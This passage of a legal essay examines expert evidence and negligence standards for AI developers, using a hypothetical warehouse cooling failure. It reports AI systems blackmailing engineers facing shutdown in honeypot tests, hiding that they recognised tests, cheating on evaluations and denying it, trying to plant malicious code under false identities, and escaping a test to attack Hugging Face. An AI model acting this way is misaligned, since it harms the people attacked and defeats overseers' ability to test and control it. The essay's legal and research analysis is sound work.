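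Alternatively, the court can order the parties to share a single joint expert. This saves money on routine questions, such as the value of the spoiled stock, but works poorly when a field is divided, because the choice of expert could decide the dispute. The rules require judges to consider whether experts are likely to disagree, and in *Daniels v Walker* (2000) the Court of Appeal said that a party with good reason to be unhappy with a joint report may be allowed another expert.

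Working for one side does not automatically disqualify an expert witness. In *Field v Leeds City Council* (1999), the Court of Appeal accepted that a council's own surveyor could give expert evidence if he was properly qualified and understood his duty to the court. This is useful where most specialists work for the industry, since excluding employees could leave the court without any experts. But the judge may give an employee's evidence less weight.

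### *Kennedy* and *TUI*

The UK Supreme Court considered what makes expert evidence admissible in *Kennedy v Cordia* (2016), a Scottish case that English judges also follow. Tracey Kennedy, a home carer, slipped on an icy path on her way to a client and injured her wrist. An engineer who specialised in health and safety testified that her employer could have supplied attachments to improve her shoes' grip. The Scottish appeal court considered much of his evidence inadmissible and rejected her claim.

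The Supreme Court restored the judgment in her favour. It held that expert evidence must help the court with its task, that the witness must have the necessary knowledge and be impartial, and that a reliable body of knowledge or experience must support the evidence. It took the last requirement from an Australian judgment by Chief Justice King, who also decided *F v R*. Practical experience can be enough, so an AI safety engineer's evidence need not rest on an established science. An expert must still give reasons, because a bare assertion carries little weight.

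In *TUI v Griffiths* (2023), the same court decided how a party must challenge an expert. Peter Griffiths became seriously ill on an all-inclusive holiday in Turkey. His expert, a microbiologist, concluded that the hotel's food or drink was probably responsible but did not fully explain why he had ruled out other sources. TUI, the tour company, presented no expert evidence at the trial and chose not to cross-examine the microbiologist, but attacked his report in its closing arguments. The trial judge dismissed the claim.

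The Supreme Court ruled for Griffiths. A party that wants the judge to reject a witness's evidence on an important point must normally put the challenge to the witness, who may have a good answer. Exceptions include cases where an expert gives no reasons or makes an obvious mistake. The rule also affects the logical-basis test, because a warehouse owner who thinks the developer's expert is illogical has to say so while that expert is still in the witness box.

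### Experts who testify together

Australian courts and tribunals pioneered concurrent evidence, or "hot-tubbing", in which opposing experts testify together. English judges have had express power to order it since 2013. The experts usually write a joint statement first, which serves as the agenda. The judge then takes them through each disagreement, and they can answer and question one another before the lawyers cross-examine them. The judge can immediately ask one expert whether the other's objection is right, instead of comparing answers given days apart.

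Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, studied the use of concurrent evidence, in which experts testify together, at its Sydney office and published the results in 2005. Most of the tribunal members who had used the method found that it made the experts' evidence easier to compare. However, the study relied mainly on participants' opinions and could not show that the tribunal's decisions were more accurate. The legal scholar Gary Edmond argued in *Merton and the Hot Tub* (2009) that reformers had too idealised a view of how scientists behave. A confident expert may also dominate a cautious one.

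Concurrent evidence would suit a dispute about AI evaluations, because a researcher can spot a flaw in a test that a barrister would miss. But it cannot produce missing data, and if both experts depend on the same few companies for work, they may share assumptions that neither will question.

### The Reference Manual's guide to AI

American judges who face unfamiliar science can consult the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*. Its fourth edition is the first to include a guide to AI, according to the Federal Judicial Center, which produced it with the National Academies. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business advocacy group, questioned the new edition's neutrality, complaining that scientists with ties to claimants' lawyers had drafted parts of it.

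Baker and Hobart (2025), in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, suggest questions for judges to ask about each AI system. They do not try to make judges AI specialists, because they expect particular techniques to change too quickly. They note that there is little case law on AI, and that even when more precedents exist, courts will have to look at how each system works in the setting where it is used. This is sensible advice for a dispute about safety testing, since an evaluation that was adequate for a chatbot may reveal little about an agent that can operate machinery.

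One of their questions is whether people are using a model for the purpose it was designed for. A judge in the warehouse case could ask the same about the developer's evaluations. If the evaluations were designed to detect harmful answers in conversation, an expert who relies on them would need to explain why they were also good evidence that the agent would leave a cooling system alone.

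## Where AI safety experts disagree and who counts as a responsible body, 2025 and 2026

An expert witness in the warehouse case would have to rely mostly on research less than two years old. Researchers disagree about whether alignment training carries over to new situations, whether tests before release predict how a model behaves afterwards, and how likely grave harm is. They do not divide neatly into two schools. Some of the best evidence on both sides of the training dispute comes from one company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

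### Does alignment training carry over to new situations?

In 2025 Anthropic reported that its own models and its competitors' sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this. It traces the failure mainly to Claude 4's alignment training, which consisted almost entirely of chat conversations. That had been enough for a chatbot, but it did not prepare the model to act by itself with software tools.

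The researchers' main tests were honeypots, invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often each copy misbehaved. They counted the training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | How often it misbehaved in the honeypots |
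|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of an assistant resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| About the same amount, with the assistant explaining its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| 85 million tokens with ethical reasons | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

Showing the model thousands of good decisions in very similar situations helped surprisingly little. The advice examples were far more efficient, even though the user faced the dilemma in them and the assistant only had to give good advice. The copy trained on advice also did best on a separate automated audit of a wider range of misbehaviour. Training directly on imitation honeypots had not improved results on such audits.

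In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about well-behaved AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, also found that the effects of training can carry over to new conditions. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But public benchmarks already existed for all ten faults, and a developer has a harder problem with a fault that nobody has thought to test for.

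*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less encouraging. Jack Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post is a research agenda, so it is weaker evidence than measured rates. But Lindsey was writing seven months after Kutasov and colleagues, about more capable models, and could point to cases in which Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes that summer's incidents partly to poor security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

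The two Anthropic posts conflict less than they appear to. Kutasov and colleagues agree that the most obvious kind of training generalises badly. They ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models, and say they cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take harmful action that their tests do not detect. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with the same alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had learned from beforehand.

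Expert testimony that "alignment training works" is therefore too vague to help a court. The court needs to know which method the developer used and how much the tests differed from the training examples. A developer whose agent had learned mainly from chat conversations could truthfully say that it had used alignment training, but this research would offer little support for deploying that agent on a customer's computer systems.

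### Do tests before release predict behaviour afterwards?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how a perfect score can mislead. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, discusses the case in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). The model scored zero for misaligned behaviour, but it had recognised that it was in a test. Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Anthropic had also trained it on honeypots much like the ones in the test, and that in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

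Testers cannot rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for finding suspicions that a model does not mention. One AI model turns the numbers inside Claude into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training the pair to reconstruct the numbers well pushes the descriptions to carry real information but does not guarantee that they are accurate, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers found cases in which it believed it was being tested but did not say so. OpenAI reports the same general problem, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt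 their answers* (2026).

If an agent behaves well in 1,000 realistic tests, the rule of three gives the same 0.3 per cent limit as it did for Dr Kerr's thousand patients. But suppose the agent recognised 900 of them as tests and would have behaved well in those anyway. Only the other 100 are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, so the limit rises to 3 per cent. If the developer does not know which tests the agent recognised, it cannot work out the limit.

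Models can spoil capability tests too, by cheating on them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave five leading models a set of hacking tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats this as a general problem. It warns that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. This is about as close to an agreed international view as the field has, and it weakens the position of any developer that relies on clean test results alone.

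Developers complain that tests can also make models look worse than they are. In 2026 AISI ran 122 trials of a hacking exercise with seven models, and in ten of the trials the agents took a total of 19 actions well outside the exercise. *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为* (Zhang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes the worst case. An agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and invented several false identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code. Anthropic, whose Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, replied that the set-up did not represent any of its models in actual use. OpenAI, whose model took the other two, said much the same.

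They were right that the conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the companies' safeguards, and it had no clear evidence of similar behaviour outside tests. Ten trials in 122 do not show that 8 per cent of customers will have the same trouble. But a developer that makes this argument while relying on favourable tests would have to explain why those tests were more realistic.

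Anthropic says it had already described both faults behind the incidents in the documents it publishes with its models. Its evaluations had found the right weaknesses but could not show where they would cause trouble. Tests seem to be much better at showing that a model has a fault than at showing that it has none. In a negligence case, a bad result is therefore strong evidence that the developer knew of a risk, but a good result is fairly weak evidence that the release was safe.

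AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that models are also becoming harder to oversee once they are in use.

### How likely is grave harm?

Estimates of the chance of a catastrophe are even less settled. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. About 15 per cent of those contacted replied, 2,778 in all. One group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5 per cent. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent.

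Those answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such a disaster and so cannot be more likely than the disaster itself. Many respondents were probably guessing, and a small change in wording doubled the estimate. The low response rate is also a problem, since people who worry about the subject may have been more likely to reply.

More discussion does not seem to bring the two sides together. In a Forecasting Research Institute exercise published in 2024, eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics debated the question for eight weeks. Afterwards, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. Both estimates had changed only slightly. The organisers had chosen participants because they disagreed, so these figures show how wide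 the gap can be, not how many experts hold each view.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a serious sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly, and that nobody will trust an AI system with important decisions until it has proved reliable on less important ones. At the other extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, because its makers could not control what goals it developed.

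Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies best to harm that an AI does in a job somebody has given it. It is less reassuring after July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a supposedly secure test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*). Nobody had trusted these agents with anything important. But an attack on a company is far less serious than human extinction, and Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion depends on abilities that these agents did not have.

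Some experts hold a view between these two. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (posted as evhub, 2025) that he thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones. Kutasov and colleagues likewise wrote in May 2026 that models were not yet capable enough for a fault like a tendency to blackmail to be catastrophic. A developer could call Hubinger as a witness to defend releasing an ordinary agent, though a claimant could quote his post to challenge the release of a much more powerful one.

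Most of this debate is irrelevant to the warehouse owner, because surveys about extinction don't measure how often an agent will switch off the wrong machine. The developer can estimate that rate from its own tests, trial use and customer complaints, which give a court better evidence than the average of many guesses. The catastrophe estimates matter only when a claimant argues that the developer should have taken an expensive precaution because much greater harm was possible.

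### Which experts could form a responsible body?

English law requires competent experts who honestly hold an opinion that can withstand logical analysis. Other courts and judges have also considered how many experts agree, whether they published their reasons before the lawsuit, whether they are independent of the defendant, and whether anyone follows the practice. Four kinds of experts might support an AI developer, and each has a different weakness.

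| Source of support | Competence | Number | Published reasons | Independence from the defendant | Actual practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety teams | High | Large for so new a field | Partial, since companies choose what to publish | None, or limited if they work for a competitor | They train, test and release models |
| Academic and non-profit researchers | High, but with less access to the newest models | Large | Usually full | Better, though companies fund some of them | They rarely release such models |
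| Government institutes | High on testing | About ten institutes | Growing | High, though they need companies' cooperation | They test models but do not release them |
| Standards bodies | Depends on the committee | Broad if the committee is | Full, once a standard exists | Mixed, because companies help to write standards | Little yet on alignment |

A group of AI safety researchers should not be too small to count as a responsible body in England, where eleven spinal surgeons were enough in *De Freitas*. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, a survey of AI safety research, roughly estimates that a single branch of interpretability has the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers. A Pennsylvania court looking for a considerable number might instead compare them with the many thousands of people who publish AI research.

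The larger group is not obviously the right one. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources and protection from being switched off. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. A court should hesitate to count people who have not studied a problem as competent supporters of the view that it is not serious. But people often go into AI safety because they are already worried, so a court that listened only to specialists would hear from a group that leans towards caution.

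Academic researchers are the obvious outsiders to consult, but some work closely with the companies. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists unsolved questions and has co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT and several non-profit groups. Chen and colleagues, like Li and Wichers, did their research in a fellowship programme that Anthropic runs. Such joint work is good for science because it gives outsiders access to models they could not build, but it also means that a university affiliation does not prove independence.

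Government institutes look like the best candidates for a responsible body, since they do not sell models. By October 2026, AISI had three years of experience testing the most advanced models, and it has argued since its first year that state bodies bring national security expertise that other evaluators lack. It is also one of ten members of an international network that completed its first best-practice guidance in 2026, according to AISI (2026). The network's members were still discussing how to evaluate agents, so the guidance is unlikely to settle what the warehouse developer should have done.

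AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents in its hacking exercise acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI tightened internet access, began to monitor tests as they run and changed how it designs them before resuming most of its work. A claimant's lawyer could use the incident to challenge a witness from AISI. But AISI published its mistake and what it did about it, and Mr Justice Green thought that a responsible expert makes concessions when appropriate.

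A more basic limitation of government institutes is that they do not decide whether to release a model. They can tell a court how good a test was, but only developers have practical experience of judging whether a sensible company would have gone ahead on the strength of it. This might not matter in New South Wales, because under *Dean v Pope* experts can approve conduct without showing that it was anyone's established practice. It would matter more to a court that wants evidence of what competent developers do.

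Formal standards would be the most convenient support, as the noise code was for the employers in *Baker v Quantum*, but they are mostly missing. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, sets out what procedures an organisation should have, but not how safe an agent must be. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that its work with companies "could later inform formal technical standards", which suggests that nobody has yet written the standards a court would want.

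### Experts who work for developers

Almost everyone who has helped decide whether to release a leading AI model works, or has worked, for a company that makes one. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the company's alignment team both develops the training and tests the resulting models. If Anthropic were sued, its best-informed witnesses would therefore be defending their own work.

The usual reply to excluding developers' employees is that doctors also judge doctors under the *Bolam* test, because nobody else knows enough, and that the same is true of AI. If a court disqualified everyone who works at a developer, the remaining witnesses would never have seen a release decision from the inside.

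The comparison with surgeons is imperfect. A surgeon who testifies for another surgeon normally works at a different hospital and has no stake in the outcome. There are also thousands of surgeons, and they can read the patient's notes. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced AI models. Their employees often own shares in them, and outsiders usually cannot see the evidence unless the company lets them. A researcher at a competing company is more like the independent surgeon, but even competitors share an interest in a standard that they all already meet.

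Researchers can be useful critics of the company that employs them. Lindsey, Hubinger, and Kutasov and colleagues all published doubts about methods their employer uses. A court can reasonably trust an employee's admission that a method has failed more than an employee's assurance that it works, because the admission is less convenient. But the company may have held back other results, good or bad.

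A court should consider company researchers' views, but it should be slow to treat those researchers as a responsible body if nobody outside the company agrees. Their support would count for much more if they had given their reasons before the dispute and outsiders had repeated the work on other models. Kutasov and colleagues ask other laboratories to try to replicate their results, and warn that their methods may depend on details of Anthropic's systems.

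### Agreement on the minimum

Experts who disagree about whether a release was safe may still agree on what every developer should do first. Twenty companies have signed commitments, first made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, to publish safety policies for their most advanced models. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the independent evaluator METR. Every policy METR studied for its original 2024 report set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A company that developed one of the most advanced models without a safety policy would have trouble finding any responsible expert to defend it.

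But a company can follow its policy and still release an agent that is not ready. The thresholds in these policies are also aimed at catastrophes, so an agent could satisfy all of them and still operate a cooling system carelessly. In the warehouse case, evidence that the developer followed the common elements would therefore prove little.

Common practice may also be out of date. AISI wrote in October 2026 that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks. AISI works closely with developers and says it does not want to impose requirements on them, so its statement is the sort of evidence Judge Hand would have wanted before deciding that a whole trade had lagged. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also expects more than custom. It asks signatories to adopt a state-of-the-art safety framework, and METR (2025) quotes the code's definition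 of "state of the art" as something that "goes beyond best practice".

A developer needs support for the claim that the minimum is enough, and general statements about alignment do not provide it. Hubinger can believe both that alignment is unsolved and that today's models are fit to release. Another researcher might be optimistic about alignment in the long run but think that this agent needed another month of testing. Lawyers on either side could quote such people misleadingly. To find out whether a responsible body supports the developer, a court has to ask its experts about a release like this one, with the same training, test results and access to customers' machines.

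Some of the apparent support may disappear when the question is asked that way. Kutasov and colleagues report the most encouraging results on alignment training, but they say their techniques are not sufficient on their own and recommend aggressive monitoring during training. If a developer had only trained its agent and run a few tests, an expert who cited these results in its defense would have to explain why the rest of their advice did not apply.

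## Legal proposals and the first lawsuits over AI developers' care, 2024 to 2026

In the warehouse case, the support of competent researchers would help the developer more under some standards of care than others, and American legal scholars disagree about which standard courts should apply. Under one proposal, the researchers' dispute would hardly matter for now, because the developer would have to pay even if it had been careful.

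### Choi's three factors

Choi (2024) argues in *AI Malpractice* that courts defer to a professional standard for doctors and lawyers because jurors too easily blame a professional for a bad result that no skill could have prevented. He rejects the usual explanation, that these professions have licences, education and codes of ethics, since American courts began deferring to doctors when medicine had little prestige and doctors were fighting among themselves.

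On his account, an occupation should be held to the professional standard if its members must rely on judgement because the science is uncertain, if that uncertainty makes some serious harm unavoidable, and if society needs the service anyway. He argued in earlier work that software developers meet all three conditions, but he considers AI modellers a weaker fit.

| Condition | Conventional software | AI models in 2024 |
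|---|---|---|
| The work depends on uncertain judgement | Yes, throughout | Yes, but mostly in the initial choices |
| Even competent work causes some serious harm | Yes | Yes |
| Society depends on the service | Yes | Not yet |

Choi expects AI experts to agree on standards more easily than software developers have. Programmers write each line of conventional software for a purpose, and a fault can appear anywhere, so a program that passes many tests may still fail the next one. AI modellers choose a network's structure, some settings and the training data, and a learning algorithm does the rest. They make many of these choices by trial and error, but the range of choices is fairly narrow, much of the other work is routine, and modellers can measure the network's performance on examples left out of training.

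That prediction seems less likely to hold for agents than for models that classify images or estimate quantities. A score on held-back examples predicts later performance only if the examples resemble real use. If an agent recognises a test and behaves better in it, that condition isn't met. Choi did warn that models often perform worse in real use than on tests.

He considers harm unavoidable because a model only approximates the world, so even a competent modeller's self-driving car will sometimes crash. But he thought in 2024 that people could still manage without AI. He also questioned whether courts should let an occupation govern itself when many of its most prominent leaders believe it cannot.

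Choi compares AI today to early aviation. In 1938 the first Restatement of Torts classed flying as ultrahazardous, because pilots could not fully control aircraft, a crash could do serious harm, and air travel was not yet common or essential. People who engage in an ultrahazardous activity are strictly liable for the harm it causes. Choi thinks strict liability suits AI for much the same reasons. As society comes to depend on AI, he thinks courts should move to ordinary reasonable care where experts agree on a baseline, and to the professional standard where experts disagree and have to use their judgement.

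The warehouse owner would win under strict liability by proving that the agent ruined the stock. Under Choi's later arrangement, the researchers' disagreement would itself be a reason to judge the developer by its own field's practices. A developer could then benefit from leaving the disagreement unresolved, as a chemical manufacturer could under a two-schools defence.

It is also unclear when the change should happen. California's lawyers wrote in November 2026 that AI systems affect nearly all aspects of daily life, and a developer could quote them to argue that its work has become essential. But people use many things they could do without, and the customer in the warehouse case could probably have managed without the agent.

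### Crootof's objections

Legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal about recent legal scholarship, agrees that strict liability is the best rule for now. She uses OpenAI to show how much it matters which rule replaces strict liability. In March 2023 the company published a description of harms its technology could cause and what it had done to reduce them. A jury applying ordinary negligence could decide that OpenAI had not done enough, but under the professional standard the company could reply that it was doing far more than most similar companies.

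Crootof objects that Choi's conditions rely on vague words such as "substantial", "serious" and "essential". Negligence law is full of vague words, which a jury usually applies to one set of facts. But a judge chooses the standard of care, and that choice can become a precedent that is hard to change. If a court declared AI developers to be professionals next year, later courts might have to keep deferring to them even after researchers found reliable tests.

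She also asks why a court should choose one standard for everything. Even in medicine, courts sometimes use the ordinary standard, for example when a pharmacist accidentally fills a prescription with the wrong drug. Choi's proposal partly answers this objection by treating different aspects of AI work differently. English judges already do something similar, as in the National Trust case about the falling branch.

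### Licensing AI engineers

The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma proposes making AI engineering a licensed profession. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products, and would have to complete standard training and follow compulsory technical and ethical rules. Tribunals of their peers could revoke their licences for malpractice. She gives the example of the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced early in the Covid-19 pandemic to diagnose patients or predict the spread of the virus. Later reviews found basic errors in the tools' training and testing and concluded that none was ready for patients, although hospitals were already using some.

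Sharma notes that Choi doubts whether the professional standard suits AI engineers, partly because the field is young and its members have not agreed on standards. She considers these reasons to create a profession, because doing so would force the field to mature. She also thinks changing the standard of care alone would do little to change how companies work. An engineer with professional duties could refuse an order to release a product too early, and could share information about risks with engineers at other companies.

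Her proposal would remove one of the main reasons American courts have given for refusing to treat programmers as professionals. It would also make deference easier to justify, because somebody other than the employer could discipline a careless engineer. But the failure of the American licensing exam suggests that few software engineers want a licence.

A licensing body would also have to decide how to treat disputed safety methods. If most of its members trusted a method, they could make it compulsory and discipline engineers who refused to rely on it. Surgeons' long confidence in radical mastectomy shows how a profession can discourage the research that would correct its mistakes. The licensing body would need to protect dissenters, at least until the evidence was much better.

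### Why early standards will be evidence

In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) reviewed American decisions about products such as cars, ladders and medical devices. They found that compliance with a standard almost never decided a case and that non-compliance was rarely enough to prove one. These findings cast doubt on the hope, shared by many companies and governments, that written standards will settle what developers have to do. The sample was fairly small, and Hurwitz and Lu disclose that they researched and drafted the article with ChatGPT, so it is better evidence of the general pattern than of the law on any one product.

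Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to use AI standards in the same way. Industry custom is persuasive when it reflects long experience of accidents, but organisations are writing AI standards before they have much of that experience. The noise code in *Baker v Quantum* had a much firmer scientific basis.

Following a management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 helps show that a company had a sensible process, but not that a particular agent was safe. A company's own rules can be more damaging to it, because courts may treat a departure from them as evidence of negligence if it increased the risk. But a published safety promise does not automatically create a duty to strangers. Courts often ask whether somebody relied on the promise or whether the company's conduct made the danger worse.

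In a dispute between groups of AI researchers, each side's expert will probably cite a different standard. The judge will have to decide whether each standard was meant for a company in the defendant's position, and whether the expert has explained how it applies. Hurwitz and Lu doubt that American courts will defer to AI engineers as they do to doctors, because engineers have no licensing system and do not regulate themselves. They think Hand's concern in *The T.J. Hooper*, that a whole trade may lag behind, is more likely to influence judges.

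Legislatures could change this. Some American states already presume that a product is not defective if it met certain standards, and a few statutes make compliance almost conclusive for particular products.

### The UK Legal Statement

In England, Choi's strict liability would probably need an Act of Parliament. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement of July 2026 concludes that people who develop or operate AI are generally liable to strangers only if they were negligent or meant to do harm. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 is stricter, but it generally applies to AI only as part of a physical product. Its cover for property damage is limited to private property, so it would not include the warehouse owner's commercial stock. The Law Commission plans to review how the Act treats software.

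The Statement distinguishes harm an AI system causes by itself from harm someone causes by misusing it. A developer is unlikely to be liable for misuse unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer should have used its power to prevent the misuse. The Taskforce compares the developer of a general-purpose system to a knife maker, who knows that some customers may commit violent crimes. A&O Shearman replies that a misused AI model could do far more widespread damage than a knife.

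The warehouse case involves no misuse, since the customer made an ordinary request. For autonomous acts like the agent's, Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce as saying that the developer or the business using the system is highly likely to be liable "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The Taskforce cannot have meant this literally, because it also says that a negligence claim requires a breach. A literal reading would make a developer pay for every foreseeable accident, including those it had taken reasonable care to prevent.

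Whittaker, a member of the expert group that supported the drafting, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that developers of general-purpose models will usually escape liability for "insufficiently tested" uses as well as unforeseeable ones. The phrase "insufficiently tested" makes more sense if it refers to customers who use a general model for a task without testing it first, because otherwise a developer could avoid liability by doing too little testing. The company in the warehouse case released an agent meant for work on customers' systems, so it would have difficulty arguing that it could not have foreseen this use.

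The Taskforce also suggests that a company may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care if it issues updates to deal with risks. That could discourage helpful updates. A&O Shearman thinks the danger is small, because failing to fix a known fault could be a breach and would make a claim more likely.

Most defendants are judged by what a reasonable person in their position would have done. Deka Chambers reports that, for software developed through machine learning, the Taskforce expects courts to focus on its training data and on tests of its outputs. A claim might fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure hard to predict. In the warehouse case, the published warnings would weaken that defence.

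Professionals are still subject to *Bolam* and *Bolitho*. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) gives the Taskforce's example of a radiologist who does not use an AI system that is good at finding tumours. The radiologist could be criticised if the decision did not withstand logical analysis. This part of the Statement is about doctors, lawyers and others who use AI in their work. It does not establish that AI developers can rely on *Bolam*, so a developer would need to argue from cases such as *Adams*, in which a council could rely on *Bolam* without having professional qualifications.

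The Statement may help claimants most when records are missing. If a developer should have recorded what went into its system but did not, a court may judge the claimant's evidence generously and the developer's critically. Experts could also fill some gaps by experiment. In the warehouse case, they could rerun the agent with an extra safeguard to see whether it still switched off the cooling.

The Statement does not bind any court, and it warns against relying on it in "any particular circumstances", as quoted by Mills & Reeve. In *AI and liability* (2026), Mishcon de Reya nevertheless expects judges to find the Statement persuasive. The Taskforce's chair, Sir Geoffrey Vos, is a leading judge.

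### California's complaint against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents taking part in an OpenAI test of hacking ability escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. They gained access to five customer datasets.

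California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. Bonta alleges that the company deliberately left out protections it uses in its public products, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. He also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

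Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares, rather than on negligence. The state can use these laws without proving a loss of its own. They also let a court order changes at the company, whereas a successful negligence claim normally leads only to compensation. The financial penalties may matter less. The maximum is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so if a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two OpenAI entities would owe at most $400,000 in total. The figure could be much larger if a court counted every misleading statement to a customer.

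The court may still have to consider how careful OpenAI was. California judges decide whether a nuisance is unreasonable partly by weighing the activity's usefulness against the gravity of the harm, which resembles the balancing in negligence. Foreseeability would show only that OpenAI should have known of the risk. Bonta's allegations of weak isolation, poor monitoring and breaches of the company's own policies are more important because they concern what OpenAI did about that risk.

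According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state was singling out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". This resembles an argument from custom, because it invites people to judge OpenAI against its competitors. Under Hand's rule in *The T.J. Hooper*, even following a universal practice would not be a complete defence.

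Pusateri's reply is also weaker than a normal argument from custom. The owner of the *T.J. Hooper* could say that other tugs lacked radios. To make the equivalent argument, OpenAI would have to show that other companies tested similar models with no better isolation or monitoring. Saying that every company has identified the problem mainly shows that OpenAI knew about it too. OpenAI could make a stronger argument by citing Britain's AI Security Institute, which also switched off safeguards for a hacking exercise and found that some agents acted against real people. That would be evidence that careful testers can make such mistakes, although the institute's exercise did not lead to an attack on the scale of OpenAI's.

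Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, adds that OpenAI pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since the attack. These may persuade a court to order fewer changes, but they do not show that the earlier safeguards were adequate. American courts also generally do not let claimants in negligence cases use later improvements to prove earlier carelessness, because that would discourage companies from making improvements.

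The court might be able to decide this case without settling the difficult scientific dispute over whether alignment training carries over to new situations. A judge can more easily understand an allegation that a company did not notice for weeks that its agents were escaping.

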